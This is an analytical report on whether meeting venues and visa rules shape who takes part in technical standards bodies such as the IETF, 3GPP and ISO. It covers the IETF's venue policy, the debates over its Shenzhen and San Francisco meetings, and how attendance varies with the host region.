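# Does meeting location and visa access shape whose views enter technical standards?

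## How standards meetings work and how attendance could become influence

A technical standard is a published document that specifies how a product, system or test should work, so that things made by different people fit together or can be compared. Participants in standards bodies write and approve these documents in committees. The committees do much of their work in writing, but they also hold meetings, which move from country to country. A participant who needs a visa for one host country may not need one for the next. People inside the standards bodies have long argued over whether a meeting's location affects only who attends or also the wording of the finished standard.

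In autumn 2018 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes core technical standards for the internet, was due to meet in Bangkok. Balazs Lengyel, an engineer at Ericsson in Hungary, had a draft to discuss there. *YANG Instance Data Files and their use for Documenting Server Capabilities* proposed a common file format for data about network equipment, mainly so that manufacturers could document in advance what a device can do (YANG is the language engineers use to describe the settings of such devices). On 4 September, two months before the meeting, Lengyel told other attendees by email that the Thai embassy had rejected his visa application that morning. The embassy found fault with the organiser's letter of invitation, which participants attach to their visa applications, and sent a 23-page template in Thai for the organisers to follow.

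Nobody who replied was sure of the rule. Hungarian tourists needed no visa for Thailand, but Lengyel understood that any business trip required one. In *Visa problems*, the email thread that followed, Aronson (2018) pointed to a Thai website according to which conferences did not count as business. Heitz (2018) had asked the Thai embassy in Washington whether an IETF meeting needed a business visa, and posted its answer, which was that business purposes require a visa. The embassy did not say whether the meeting counted as business. Fiebig (2018), an academic at Delft in the Netherlands, listed the papers needed for the business visa, including a Thai company's list of shareholders and its balance sheet, and feared having to skip the meeting. Lengyel asked the organisers to have the Thai host contact the embassy.

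The IETF's (2018) minutes list Lengyel as a presenter on 6 November, but it is unclear from them whether he was in the room or on a remote link. Colleagues questioned the draft, and the group wanted the detailed use cases moved to an appendix. In February 2022 the IETF published Lengyel's specification on the same subject, *A File Format for YANG Instance Data*. The visa took up Lengyel's time and worried him, but there is no sign that it changed the text. One case cannot show whether the draft would have fared worse if nobody had been there to defend it.

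### Why the wording is worth travelling for

Most standards are voluntary, but according to the World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations*, part of its World Development Report for 2025, a voluntary standard becomes mandatory when national legislation refers to it. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which came into force with the World Trade Organization in the mid-1990s, encourages governments to base their rules on international standards, so that differing national requirements do not block imports. Governments may deviate for reasons such as health, security or geography, but wording that a committee agrees on in one city can still end up in the law of a country that sent nobody. Governments seem to have expected this, as national standards bodies from poorer countries joined the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in large numbers in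 1993, in anticipation of the new trade rules.

Companies have commercial reasons to care what a standard contains. Hill (2017), in *Analyst Angle*, gave a regular attendee's account of 3GPP, the body that writes the specifications for mobile networks. Phone makers and network suppliers need a single standard so that one maker's phones work on another supplier's network. Each would also like the standard to match the products it already plans, or to include features on which it may hold patents, because a company whose patented method is part of the standard can ask for royalties from everyone who builds to it. Network operators push for particular features, support for a particular frequency band, or a timetable that suits their own launch.

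### Three bodies, three ways of deciding

The IETF, 3GPP and ISO differ most in whom they admit and in how they close an argument.

| | IETF | 3GPP | ISO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Any individual; no formal membership | Delegates of member companies | National delegations, one national body per country |
| How often they meet | Three main meetings a year, plus online interim meetings | Each group at least once a quarter | Each committee sets its own calendar |
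| How they decide | Rough consensus, which a chair judges without a vote | Compromise among companies, with formal votes as a fallback | Consensus among experts, then a ballot of national bodies |
| Between meetings | Mailing lists, where most of the work takes place | Email lists and preparation inside companies | Written comments and ballots |

At the IETF, drafting happens in working groups, small committees that each handle a few specifications. *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz, Schinazi and Bradner, 2026), a proposed revision of the groups' rules, restates the founding principle that anyone may participate and that people contribute as individuals, not as representatives of organisations. The groups decide by rough consensus, in which participants answer objections and a chair judges whether the group broadly agrees. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick,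 2014) traces the custom of humming for an option in a meeting to this rejection of majority rule. Groups are less strict in practice. In Bangkok, the chairs of Lengyel's group asked for a show of hands from people who supported adopting a draft.

A hum or a show of hands measures only the views of people who are present, but the rules also protect those who are absent. btw.media's *Mailing list consensus after the mailing list declines* summarises the 1998 rules, under which a group must not exclude people who can take part only by email, and the mailing list must review any meeting decision that is new to it or differs materially from what it had agreed. Several entries in the Bangkok minutes end with a note to confirm on the list. The Bangkok group settled a good deal in the room and used the list as a check, so the World Bank overstates the case when it describes IETF decisions as made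 by email rather than in meetings. The strength of that check depends on whether anybody reads the list closely enough to object. At a session in July 2026, participants heard that the draft rules now refer to "public fora", including chat groups and collaborative tools, instead of mailing lists (IETF, 2026).

The IETF counted 143,903 messages to its mailing lists and 258 fully online interim meetings in 2025. Its main meetings had 4,662 registrations, 43% of them remote.

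3GPP relies more heavily on people being together. Hill describes meetings of three to five days, with sessions that start at eight or nine in the morning and run until the evening, sometimes past midnight. Companies submit their documents in advance and get a few minutes each to present them. Contested points then move to breakout rooms, the hallway and the back of the main room, where rivals look for a compromise. For many delegates this is a full-time job. A single venue decision can affect many of them at once. In its *3GPP Working Group Meetings Invitation*, ATIS, the American industry association that hosts some of the meetings, called fifteen working groups to one convention centre in Calgary for the same week of November 2026. But Hill also thought that far more happens between meetings than during them, because companies use the time to do research, float ideas with possible allies,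 and finish unresolved items on the email list.

In ISO, one national body represents each country and casts its vote. According to ISO, each national body chooses its level of participation in each committee. Participating members, or P-members, vote on drafts, while observing members can comment but not vote. The World Bank adds that ISO expects P-members to vote on every official ballot. A draft therefore needs agreement first from the experts who write it in a working group and then from the countries. The World Bank considers this process slower than the IETF's but more representative.

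### From a visa to a sentence in the standard

For the place of a meeting to change a standard, four things have to hold in a row.

1. Access: a person can enter the host country and pay for the trip.
2. Attendance: the person goes.
3. Standing: being there brings the person a hearing, allies, office or a vote.
4. Text: that standing changes the wording of the standard.

An entry barrier is anything that stops or discourages a person from entering the host country, such as a refused visa, an employer's own travel rule or uncertainty about the requirements. One of Lengyel's correspondents argued that being unable to find out whether a visa is needed was itself a barrier. The IETF's *Visas and Letters of Invitation* states that a letter of invitation confirms a participant's registration but does not guarantee a visa. Applying is harder for people who travel to 3GPP meetings frequently. ATIS's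 *Visa Application Guidance for U.S. Meetings* warns of long waits for interviews and urges delegates to apply before the preceding 3GPP meeting has taken place, so a delegate may have to start on the next visa before leaving for the current trip.

Funding also affects who attends. In surveys after several meetings, the IETF found that a fairly constant proportion of remote participants would have preferred to attend in person, and that most of these lacked the funding. A World Bank and ISO survey of 116 national standards bodies found that in 2024 those in high-income countries sent an average of 525 delegates each to ISO committee plenaries, while those in low-income countries sent nine. The medians, 58 and one, better represent a typical body because a few very large delegations raise the averages. Travel costs explain only part of the gap, since poorer countries also join far fewer committees.

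Deterred participants, who would have attended but never applied for a visa or registered, do not appear in visa or registration records. After the IETF's 2024 Vancouver meeting, an organiser explained in the email thread *llc/iesg* that the IETF normally knows how many people failed to get visas because it refunds them the difference between the onsite and remote fees. This count excludes anyone who looked at the visa rules and gave up before paying, so it is a lower limit on the number of people whom visa rules kept from attending onsite.

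A hybrid meeting has both onsite participants, who attend in person, and remote participants, who join over the internet. The IETF's hybrid meeting in Vienna in July 2026 had 1,224 onsite participants and 555 remote participants (IETF, 2026). Many people follow the work without attending meetings. In figures for its Vienna plenary, the IETF (2026) reported that 44% of its community had never participated in any meeting.

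The usual way to detect whether location affects attendance is to measure the host-region effect, the rise in attendance from a region when it hosts the meeting compared with when the meeting is held elsewhere. DNS Research Federation's *Making sense of the Internet* put the United States' share of attendance in Vancouver at 40.1%, which is typical for a meeting in North America. That figure alone does not show a host-region effect, because the United States might supply the largest group anywhere. Showing one requires the US share at meetings in Europe and Asia, and preferably the headcounts too, since a country's share also rises when fewer people attend from other countries. Attendance figures also don't show why an organisation stayed away. Dano (2019), in *Souring US-China Relations Could Cast Shadow Over 5G Standards-Setting Process*, reported that the American operators Sprint and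 AT&T and the public-safety network FirstNet did not attend a 3GPP meeting in Shenzhen. Some in the industry suspected politics, but the three organisations gave no reasons.

Standing in a standards body takes more than one meeting to build. Hill noted that 3GPP's delegates elect their chairs from among themselves, and that those they elect have long experience of the process and the respect of their peers. The World Bank reports the IETF's own estimate that participants need 15 to 20 years to feel they have a solid understanding of how it works. If standing builds that slowly, missing one meeting probably does little harm, while missing every second meeting for a decade could rule out a career in standards. This is presumably why the IETF's venue policy, as its board restated it in *IETF 127 San Francisco reassessment*, tries to keep onerous entry rules from always falling on the same attendees.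 A single meeting can still matter if the missing person already holds office, or if a rule ties votes or office to attendance. Days before its November 2014 meeting in Honolulu, the IETF (2014) reported that three members of its nominating committee, which selects the IETF's chair and area directors, had been without visas, along with 25 other Chinese participants. Most cases were resolved after organisers lobbied embassies and the State Department, but a handful were not.

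The Bangkok minutes contain a small example of how a discussion in a meeting can affect a text's progress. Two days after Lengyel's presentation, Joe Clarke presented the same working group with a list of requirements for handling successive versions of YANG models, on behalf of the team that had drafted it. Rob Shakir objected to a requirement about fixing bugs in older versions, arguing that it saved a cost network operators already had to bear, and wanted a whole sentence removed. Others joined in, one of them over the meeting's chat channel. Clarke said the team had thought its requirements complete until about ten minutes earlier, and withdrew the request for the group to adopt them. The text stalled within a single session because of who was arguing. The minutes cannot settle whether the same objection would have worked as well by email a week later, and they do not show that Shakir's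 passport or air fare affected the outcome.

Evidence for one link in the chain from access to attendance to influence on the text is therefore not evidence for the next. Attendance figures by country can help show whether access affects attendance, but not whether attendance affects the text. A finding that frequent attendees get more of their proposals adopted does not show that attending was the cause, because employers will pay to send people who already have influence or a strong proposal to defend. The effects also multiply along the chain, so a large early effect can become a small one by the end. As a hypothetical example, if a venue cut a region's attendance by 30%, and the region lost 1% of its influence on the text for every 10% of attendance it lost, it would lose 3% of its influence, which would be very hard to find in any record.

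The chain from visa access to influence may also break at a different step in each body. A 3GPP member company whose engineer cannot get a visa can send a colleague with another passport, so the company's view may still be heard at the meeting. An ISO national body can vote on the finished draft without travelling, but by then the working group's experts have already chosen most of the wording. In the IETF, a person who cannot attend has no formal substitute but can still contribute through the mailing list.

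## Four views of whether the meeting place matters

In 2026, the IETF held two of its three main meetings in places that some participants had urged it to avoid. IETF 125 was in Shenzhen in March, and IETF 127 was in San Francisco in November. People argued about both locations for years beforehand, mostly on public mailing lists, and four views came up repeatedly. Some people hold more than one.

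### Place decides who is heard

In January 2017 Kaveh Ranjbar was due in Los Angeles for a board workshop of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. He comes from Tehran and had Iranian and Dutch passports, with a multiple-entry US visa in the Dutch one. But a new executive order barred people from Iran and several other countries from entering the US, so he stayed in Amsterdam. He also expected to miss the IETF's Chicago meeting that March, where he was to become a liaison to the committee that then chose the IETF's venues. In a post reprinted in CircleID's *Must IETF, ICANN Stop Meeting in the U.S.?* (2017), he wrote that he would of course join the relevant meetings remotely, "but that is beyond the point".

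CircleID also reported that Walid Al-Saqaf, a Yemeni member of the Internet Society's board, could not go to Chicago. The Internet Society is a non-profit that signed the IETF's venue contracts at the time. A commenter, Anthony Rutkowski, argued that a global organisation that meets in such a country bars members who have a right to be present. The IETF's leaders wrote that policies of this kind harmed its work, but that it was too late to move the Chicago meeting.

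Ranjbar is a good test case because he had a visa, an office waiting for him and a standing invitation. The host country kept him away, rather than a lack of skill, money or employer support. He lost the chance to take part in person, but nobody has pointed to a text that came out differently without him.

The argument returned in 2025. Alston (2025), in *Travel Bans and IETF 127*, cited a newspaper's list of 43 countries whose citizens might face US travel bans or visa restrictions. Of these, 22 were in Africa, and he could not see how the IETF could meet in a country "effectively barring entry to so many participants". The next day, at a plenary in Bangkok, several people said they could not attend meetings in the United States, citing the safety of transgender people, changes in visa policy and treatment at the border, according to an automated summary, *IETF 122 Bangkok Plenary Session*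 (2025). Lear (2025), who had edited the IETF's venue policy, wrote that he would not attend because going to San Francisco would put him or people close to him at risk.

### Skills and employers decide, and the place follows

In late 2023, Shashank Yadav noticed in the IETF's attendance figures that participation from a country or region rises when the meeting is held there. He called this a "prison of geography" and asked whether the IETF had considered ways out of it. Carpenter (2023), in *IETF Meeting Data*, replied that the IETF's geographical spread broadly matches where people have developed internet technology, as opposed to where they have used it. He wrote that this "naturally enough" strongly affects the choice of meeting places.

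On this view, who participates shapes where meetings are held. A meeting in a country with few protocol engineers might draw many local visitors for a week but leave the drafts much as they were. The role of employers supports this view, because they decide which engineers have time to write a draft and which may travel. About half of the IETF's participants come from industry, and at the Vienna plenary in July 2026 its chair, Roman Danyliw, thanked the employers who largely pay for the work of its area directors (IETF transcript). A company with a stake in a specification will usually find somebody to defend it, wherever the meeting is.

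Carpenter said that he had not done a study. His explanation also concerns the long-run average, whereas Yadav had asked about the swings from one meeting to the next, so both could be right. Another participant in the thread objected that India and the other large emerging economies have many developers but have hosted far fewer meetings, perhaps because they lack sponsors and precedent. If so, meeting locations depend on money and habit as much as on where skilled developers are.

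Krishnan (2020), *High-Level Guidance for the Meeting Policy of the IETF*, describes the early meetings in Amsterdam and Yokohama as experiments that opened Europe and Asia as regular destinations. These meetings may have brought engineers in, or the IETF may have gone where engineers already were, so this history doesn't settle whether location matters.

### The burden should be shared

The IETF officially accepts that the meeting place matters, and its policy starts from the premise that every country keeps some people out. That policy, BCP 226 ("Best Current Practice"), consists of four RFCs, the numbered documents the IETF publishes.

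RFC 8718 contains the aims and the criteria. Under the text that Lear (2020), in *IETF Plenary Meeting Venue Selection Process*, edited, organisers should minimise situations in which onerous entry rules keep people away. Failing that, they should spread meetings out so that the same attendees do not always face such rules. They should also avoid countries whose laws effectively exclude people on grounds that include race, religion, gender identity and citizenship. Then come three things that organisers should not aim for:

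- Politics: they do not choose or reject a venue in order to endorse or condemn a country.
- Maximal attendance: a full hall is no use if active contributors who disagree are not there to settle their differences.
- Tourism.

The mandatory criteria include enough space, wheelchair access and an internet connection without limits that materially affect its use. If a city fails one of these, the organisers must not sign a contract. If they discover the failure after signing, they must tell participants and deal with it case by case. Visas fall in a lower tier of "important" criteria, which organisers may trade off against one another and balance over several meetings. Under Lear's text, visa rules and other travel barriers should still let the great majority of people who want to attend do so. In 2017 CircleID had quoted a similar criterion on travel barriers as mandatory.

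Under an earlier draft of the rule, barriers were to be unlikely to impede attendance by an overwhelming majority. Lear (2017) applied that draft to San Francisco and found that it did not work. The city would have passed because most people could get there, but a significant number could not, and he thought the rule was meant for them. The published version is stricter, so a venue that shuts out a large minority now fails. It does not give a percentage, but the organisers used 80% of attendees in their 2024 report on Shenzhen.

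RFC 8719, by Krishnan, sets out the 1-1-1-* rotation rule. Meetings should be divided roughly equally between North America, Europe and Asia over several years, with an occasional exploratory meeting, marked by the asterisk, elsewhere or in another format. Krishnan deliberately left the boundaries of the regions undefined. The rule spreads travel among the people who already attend, and inconvenient meeting hours among those who join remotely. This policy is close to Carpenter's reasoning, and it leaves Africa and South America eligible only for exploratory meetings. Krishnan expected revisions and suggested that they could be based on where draft authors had lived over the preceding five years.

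The IETF originally required its participants' consensus to meet in an exploratory city, but never to meet in an ordinary city in the three regions. *IETF Meeting Venue Requirements Review* (RFC 9712; Daley and Turner, 2025) removed that requirement, partly because low turnout at some exploratory meetings had shown that consensus did not predict whether a city would work as a venue.

RFC 9137 covers a venue that goes wrong after the booking. Duke (2021), in *Considerations for Cancellation of IETF Meetings*, laid out the procedure:

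1. The organisers judge whether a "major event" has put the earlier assessment in doubt. Duke's examples include changes in visa policy that might make a venue inaccessible to numerous attendees.
2. If the event comes more than fourteen weeks before the meeting and the meeting clearly cannot go ahead, the organisers must give their reasons and consult on a remedy. In less clear cases they should consult on the timetable and criteria, publish an assessment, and seek the approval of the steering group and the chair of the IETF's sister research body.
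3. If it comes later, the organisers collect information on travel bans and similar obstacles, and the steering group and the research chair judge whether enough people will come. Duke discouraged a simple head count and suggested asking whether most working groups would have a critical mass of key people.
4. The remedies, in order of preference, are to move to a more accessible venue nearby, go online, postpone, or cancel.

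The best argument for sharing the burden is that nobody has found a way to remove it. The IETF's *Final response to meeting venue consultations* (2023) reports that the organisers looked for a fixed set of countries, however small, that nearly all participants could enter, and concluded that this was not feasible. They therefore wanted a pool of countries large enough to "distribute the pain". Stewart Bryant, replying to Alston, proposed a neutral country such as Switzerland and perhaps a single permanent venue. People who need a visa for Switzerland would then have to apply for every meeting, while most Europeans and Americans would not have to apply at all.

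### Shenzhen and the steering group's minimum

In May 2023, the IETF Administration LLC, which runs the IETF's meetings and finances, asked participants what they thought of four cities as meeting places, including Beijing and Shenzhen. Some feared that border officials would demand passwords or that state agents would put spyware on their laptops. Others said their employers restricted travel to China or the devices staff could take there. Participants disagreed on whether these rules were a rational response to conditions in China or a self-imposed problem that the IETF could ignore.

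The organisers left both matters out of their assessment. They argued that device security was highly subjective, that the US State Department did not recognise it as a problem in its travel advisories, and that people made similar complaints about many countries, including those with the most IETF participants. But they required the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which manages the standards process, to confirm that a meeting in the chosen city could still serve its purpose.

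By June 2024, the IETF LLC's *IETF Venue Assessment Report* (2024) had found that Shenzhen met every criterion and recommended approval. It also referred the city to the steering group (IESG), because many commenters had said that company policies on devices and data would prevent them from participating normally. The IESG replied in its *Community survey on IETF 125 venue* (2024) that it could not judge this without asking people about their plans, and it surveyed everyone who had attended since IETF 114. In September, Danyliw (2024) announced on the IESG's behalf that a venue in China would meet the requirements.

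Hopps (2024), in *IETF 125 Decision and Survey Summary*, called the same survey's results horrible. They implied that 49% fewer people would attend onsite and that 62% of the North Americans who would normally come would not. He asked whether there were no better choices in Asia, and thought the IETF should at least try to maximise participation. BCP 226 rejects that aim because the people who disagree need to meet, but losing so many North Americans could defeat that purpose too.

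Others worried about local conditions. StJohns (2024) quoted a US security report's warnings of arbitrary detentions, exit bans and hotel room searches, and doubted that a venue that met the IETF's minimums on paper would meet them in practice. Jacobsen (2024) recalled that before the 2010 Beijing meeting, the hotel proposed a clause that the IETF never signed. The clause would have let the hotel end the event immediately if a presentation showed disrespect to Chinese culture or raised human rights without government approval. When StJohns asked what restrictions the steering group would refuse, Danyliw answered that the group had prepared no such list and relied on BCP 226.

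Jay Daley, the LLC's executive director, told StJohns in 2024 that he expected an open network that allowed encrypted connections to company systems, with a filter on some sites that the Chinese government considers highly illegal. Participants would take login details on paper slips from a bowl, and nobody would record who took which. Four days before the meeting, the IETF (2026) announced that the login rules had become stricter again. The network stayed open, but the IETF would have to hand over connection records afterwards, including account names, internet addresses and part of each device's hardware address. It was already due to share the names behind the accounts. StJohns had complained that conditions in 2010 changed after the IETF had signed, and the late change to the login rules supported his concern.

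The steering group's decision later became a standard for judging other venues. In June 2025 Daley wrote for the LLC's board that the steering group had "effectively set a lower bound" on the core contributor participation needed for a productive meeting, but he gave no figure. Hardie (2025) found two possible figures in the decision. The first, 22%, was the onsite attendance at IETF 113, which met in Vienna as pandemic restrictions were easing. The second, 51%, was the attendance predicted for China. It isn't clear that the two percentages measure the same thing. A minimum of 22% would allow almost any venue that a government had not closed, while 51% would rule out a city that kept half the regulars away. Daley did not choose between them in his next reply.

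### Why San Francisco lost the 2018 meeting and kept the 2026 one

According to Daley (2025), the IETF first booked San Francisco for IETF 102 in July 2018, deferred the booking to July 2021, and deferred it again, to IETF 127, because of the pandemic. The board's predecessors moved the booking in 2017, but the board refused to move it in 2025.

The predecessor was the IETF Administrative Oversight Committee (IAOC), which Ranjbar was to join as a liaison. The IAOC's *IETF 102* (2017) announced a move to Montreal and gave the reasons. The United States had tried to bar people from several countries and had increased searches of travellers' devices, courts had blocked some of these measures, and nobody could predict the situation a year later. The committee's advisers saw no reason to expect border conditions to improve for non-citizens, and recommended "the conservative action to minimize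 attendee risk". The committee expected the move to cost no more than $100,000, and possibly nothing if it rebooked the San Francisco hotel for another year.

The evidence was thin. The committee had 366 survey responses, 211 from outside the United States. Of those living abroad, 15%, or about 32 people, said that worry over US travel restrictions had kept them from Chicago. Daigle (2017), the committee's chair, noted that the sample was not representative and that 45 people who had stayed away were not troubled by the US situation. The committee was acting mainly on a forecast. The survey did suggest that moving the meeting abroad would lose few US attendees, since only one US resident who planned to attend said they would probably refuse to travel abroad.

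In 2025 the burden of proof was instead on those who wanted a change. In March the LLC's board thought a change inappropriate without "clear evidence of a direct issue". After the objections in Bangkok it invited comments, and it made its final decision at a retreat in May. Daley announced that the meeting would go ahead because it remained consistent with BCP 226 and would attract enough people to be financially and technically viable. Cancelling the contracts would have cost several hundred thousand dollars, according to the summary of the Bangkok plenary.

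Participants pressed the matter again at the Madrid plenary in July, and the IETF LLC board answered with a list of questions and replies. It said that the IETF had moved the 2018 meeting before BCP 226 existed, that an earlier San Francisco meeting had drawn reasonable attendance and good sponsorship, and that the board had received as many requests to keep the venue as to move it. It also said it would not take a stance on US border policy, because BCP 226 rules out choosing venues for political reasons.

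On RFC 9137, the board answered that no major event had occurred, because border officials had detained or refused only a small proportion of travellers. The board therefore did not have to publish an assessment or seek the steering group's approval, although it had said in May that it had reassessed the meeting. A count of people stopped at the border also leaves out those who were deterred from attending, and the objectors were mostly talking about them.

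Objectors also accused the board of treating the two cities unequally. Hardie pointed out that the LLC had asked the steering group whether a meeting in Shenzhen would work, but had not asked about San Francisco and had instead cited the Shenzhen answer. He asked why, since the steering group is in charge of the standards process and part of the risk was to that process. The board replied that Shenzhen had been ambiguous because company travel rules and device restrictions might have kept too many core participants away, while San Francisco was clear because attendance was likely to be well above the steering group's minimum. The board promised to consult the group again in any similarly unclear case.

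That reply is reasonable but incomplete. San Francisco was already booked, and nobody had predicted that the meeting there would lose half its usual attendance. But the 2023 policy had listed the steering group's confirmation as part of assessing any city, not only doubtful ones, and Hardie found no announcement that this had changed. The board was also judging San Francisco against a minimum that the board had not quantified.

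The board told people unwilling to travel to San Francisco that participants from some countries, mainly in Africa and Asia, regularly report onerous visa processes and difficult treatment at borders. In other words, some Europeans and Americans now faced a problem that others had always had. This is the board's most persuasive argument, but it answers only objections about entry rules. The 2023 policy lets a country host if its entry rules discriminate by nationality, as long as the burden rotates, but not if they discriminate by gender identity. Transgender participants had raised concerns about their safety in Bangkok, which the board did not mention in its replies.

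Both meetings took place, with 801 people onsite in Shenzhen and more than 900 in San Francisco.

### Format matters more than place

If every country excludes somebody, one answer is to stop meeting in a single country. In the same 2023 exchange with Carpenter, Yadav asked why the IETF didn't simply meet online, since that seemed to produce the most participation. Speakers at the Bangkok plenary proposed all-remote meetings and meetings at several sites at once. The steering group reported there that 40% of published RFCs had at least one author who took part only remotely. That gives the proposals some support, because it shows that remote authors get documents through, but RFCs often have several authors, so many of the remote ones may have had a co-author in the room.

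Daley disputed the premise that fully online meetings drew the most people. He wrote that the public statistics undercounted onsite attendance at recent meetings, and that the correct figures did not support the premise. He added that participants had reported in surveys that they were more satisfied with hybrid meetings, and that steering group work on productivity had shown a notable drop when the IETF met only online, though he did not have the reference to hand. He had not been able to compare regional participation across formats, which is the most important comparison here because the claim is that online meetings would let in people whom venues shut out.

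As a compromise, the IETF has tried remote rooms, which have their own sound and video equipment and connect to the main meeting from elsewhere, so that people who cannot travel to the host country can at least gather with each other. Wood (2025), in *Consultation on Meeting Remote Rooms Experiment*, put the idea to participants before the Shenzhen meeting. The IETF LLC estimated that each room would cost $1,500 to $3,000 and thought it could support four to six per meeting. Daley told the Vienna plenary that nobody had requested a room for that meeting, but he suspected that some people would want one for San Francisco. With so few rooms, the scheme could help a group of excluded people in one city, but not individuals scattered across twenty countries.

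Going online would not remove geography either. Somebody still has to join a remote meeting at three in the morning, which is why Krishnan's rotation covers remote participants too. When a venue fails, the IETF's settled policy, set out in Duke's order of remedies, is to try moving to a nearby city before going online.

### Where the views part

The four views differ least on whether the venue changes attendance. The steering group approved Shenzhen knowing that its survey predicted the meeting would lose about half its onsite participants, and Carpenter did not deny the swings that Yadav had noticed. They disagree more about which absences count. The organisers' visa test covers people the host's rules keep out, while the objectors also count those who stay away out of fear or because their employer forbids the trip.

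The deeper disagreement is over whether attendance changes the text. If Carpenter is right, engineers and their employers settle most of the content wherever they meet, and a missing participant makes little difference to the standard. Ranjbar's and Alston's complaints would still be about fairness, but not about the content of the standards. BCP 226 falls in between. In Krishnan's account, meetings resolve issues left open on the mailing lists, so an absence should matter most where people disagree. The disputes over Shenzhen and San Francisco were about who would attend, and nobody named a specification that would have turned out differently.

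The last question is whether remote access can substitute for attending in person. Ranjbar could join remotely but considered that irrelevant. Duke conceded that even a much smaller meeting might succeed if enough people joined online. If remote access is a good substitute, people who refused to go to San Francisco or could not go to Shenzhen lost little by staying home. Otherwise, a policy of sharing the burden means participants take turns losing influence.

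## How attendance at IETF meetings changes with the host country

The IETF meeting in Vienna in July 2026 had 1,224 in-person attendees, compared with 666 in Brisbane in March 2024. Remote attendance varied much less, from about 550 to about 730 at the meetings with firm counts.

| Meeting | Onsite | Remote | Onsite share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisbane, March 2024 | 666 | 592 | 53% |
| Bangkok, March 2025 | 752 | 549 | 58% |
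| Madrid, July 2025 | 950 to 1,160 (estimate) | 530 to 770 (estimate) | 55% to 67% |
| Montreal, November 2025 | 942 | 683 | 58% |
| Shenzhen, March 2026 | 801 | 734 | 52% |
| Vienna, July 2026 | 1,224 | 555 | 69% |

The Brisbane figures come from the IETF's participant list, and those for Shenzhen and Vienna come from its proceedings. Kowalik and Simmen, who attended the Montreal meeting for the German domain registry DENIC, reported the figures for that meeting. The Bangkok figures come from BTW Media's *IETF 122 post meeting survey reveals mixed feedback*.

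Madrid's figures are estimates, made by subtracting the Bangkok and Montreal registrations from the 4,662 that the IETF counted for its three meetings in 2025. That leaves between 1,610 and 1,740 for Madrid. A chart in the IETF's Vienna plenary slides appears to show that 67% of these were onsite, which would be about 1,100 people. But the IETF also reported that 43% of the year's registrations were remote, which would put only about 950 people onsite in Madrid. *IETF Plenary* (2025), an automated summary of the Madrid plenary, reports the largest onsite attendance since the pandemic but gives no number.

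The European meetings drew the most people and those in Asia and Australia the fewest, with Montreal in between. Part of Vienna's lead over Brisbane reflects two years of growth rather than location, since onsite attendance at the Asian and Australian meetings rose each year, from 666 to 752 to 801. New subjects may also have raised attendance, as the Shenzhen and Vienna programmes had many sessions on protocols for AI agents. In Vienna, 22% of participants were at their first IETF meeting, compared with 14% in Bangkok according to *IETF Chair & IESG Report* (Danyliw, 2025).

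The Shenzhen meeting is the hardest to interpret. The steering group's survey had implied that 49% fewer people would attend onsite, but onsite attendance was only 15% lower than in Montreal four months earlier and 7% higher than in Bangkok, the previous Asian meeting. The forecast may have been wrong, because people who had said they would stay away came after all. Or it may have been right about the regulars, and local people filled the gap. If only 51% of a normal crowd of 750 to 950 had come, between 320 and 420 other people would have had to make up the rest, and China has enough network engineers for that. The headcount fits both explanations, but the second would mean that about half the regulars stayed away.

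### One meeting, several totals

The IETF has published at least three totals for the Shenzhen meeting. Its statistics page (IETF, 2026) lists 1,850 registrations, 813 of them in person. Its proceedings list 801 onsite and 734 online participants, for a total of 1,535. *IETF 125 post-meeting survey* (Gohil and Mustafa, 2026) lists 1,515 registered participants, 730 of them remote, which leaves 785 onsite.

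Almost all of the disagreement is about remote participants. The three onsite figures are within 4% of each other, but the remote figures run from 730 to 1,037, if everyone on the statistics page who did not register in person counts as remote. Other meetings show the same pattern. Towards the end of the Vienna meeting, the IETF reported 1,230 onsite and 672 remote registrations, while its proceedings later listed 1,224 and 555. In Bangkok, Danyliw's slides on the fourth day showed 764 onsite and 606 remote, against 752 and 549 in the later survey. *Event Wrap* (2025), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry for internet addresses, put the Bangkok total at 1,424, higher than either of those totals. The most likely explanation is that the lower figures leave out people who registered to join remotely and never logged in, while most people who register to attend in person do turn up. Onsite counts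 are therefore the safer basis for comparing venues.

Comparisons with earlier decades have a similar problem. Danyliw told the Vienna plenary that the meeting's turnout of about 1,900 was the largest since San Diego in December 2000, but about 670 of those were remote registrations. The IETF began broadcasting all its sessions with free remote registration only in November 2015 (Andrade, Braga and colleagues, 2018, *In-Person and Remote Participation Review at IETF*). Nearly everyone presumably attended the San Diego meeting in person, so Vienna's onsite attendance was about a third smaller.

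Some older lists also include people who registered but never came. Migault (2022), in *CO2eq*, counted 1,618 attendees for the November 2017 Singapore meeting, a total that combines onsite, remote and "not-arrived" participants.

Figures by country are even less reliable. In 2023 the IETF LLC's Daley warned that the public statistics page undercounted recent onsite meetings. He pointed to a second page with correct totals, but said its breakdown by region was wrong. The Shenzhen page may instead overcount, since its total is the highest of the three. In the same thread as Daley's warning, Carpenter explained that the published participant lists show each person's country only from IETF 72 (2008) onwards. For earlier meetings, a researcher would probably have to work through the lists by hand.

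The charts on the statistics page also don't show small delegations separately. The page for a single meeting groups countries with ten or fewer registrations under "Other", and the IETF's timeline of all meetings is limited to ten categories. Measuring a host-region effect requires a count of a country's participants when the meeting is somewhere else, and for countries that seldom host, that count is the one most likely to end up under "Other".

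Participants state their own country, and some change it between meetings. Daley was listed under the United Kingdom in Brisbane and New Zealand in Montreal, and the listed country of an engineer from the security company Yubico changed from Chile to Canada. The country is often where a person lives or works, so the lists do not show who needed a visa. An Indian citizen who works in California and has to apply for a Canadian visa will usually be listed under the United States.

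### Working out the host-region effect

The host-region effect can be written as a ratio:

host-region effect = people from the region at a meeting held there ÷ people from the region at a meeting held elsewhere

A value of 1 means that the venue made no difference to that region. The ratio uses headcounts instead of shares, which also depend on how many people come from elsewhere. The two measures are related as follows:

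ratio of shares = ratio of headcounts × (total attendance elsewhere ÷ total attendance at the home meeting)

If the home meeting is small, the shares exaggerate the effect, and if it is large they understate it.

The IETF's attendance lists for Brisbane and Montreal are alphabetical. The entries up to the surname Ginoza form a sample of 187 of the 666 people onsite in Brisbane and 277 of the 942 in Montreal.

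| Country or region of onsite participants | Brisbane | Montreal | Montreal ÷ Brisbane |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63 | 122 | 1.9 |
| Canada | 4 | 35 | 8.8 |
| Europe | 43 | 81 | 1.9 |
| Australia | 37 | 3 | 0.08 |
| China | 14 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Everywhere else | 26 | 32 | 1.2 |
| Total | 187 | 277 | 1.5 |

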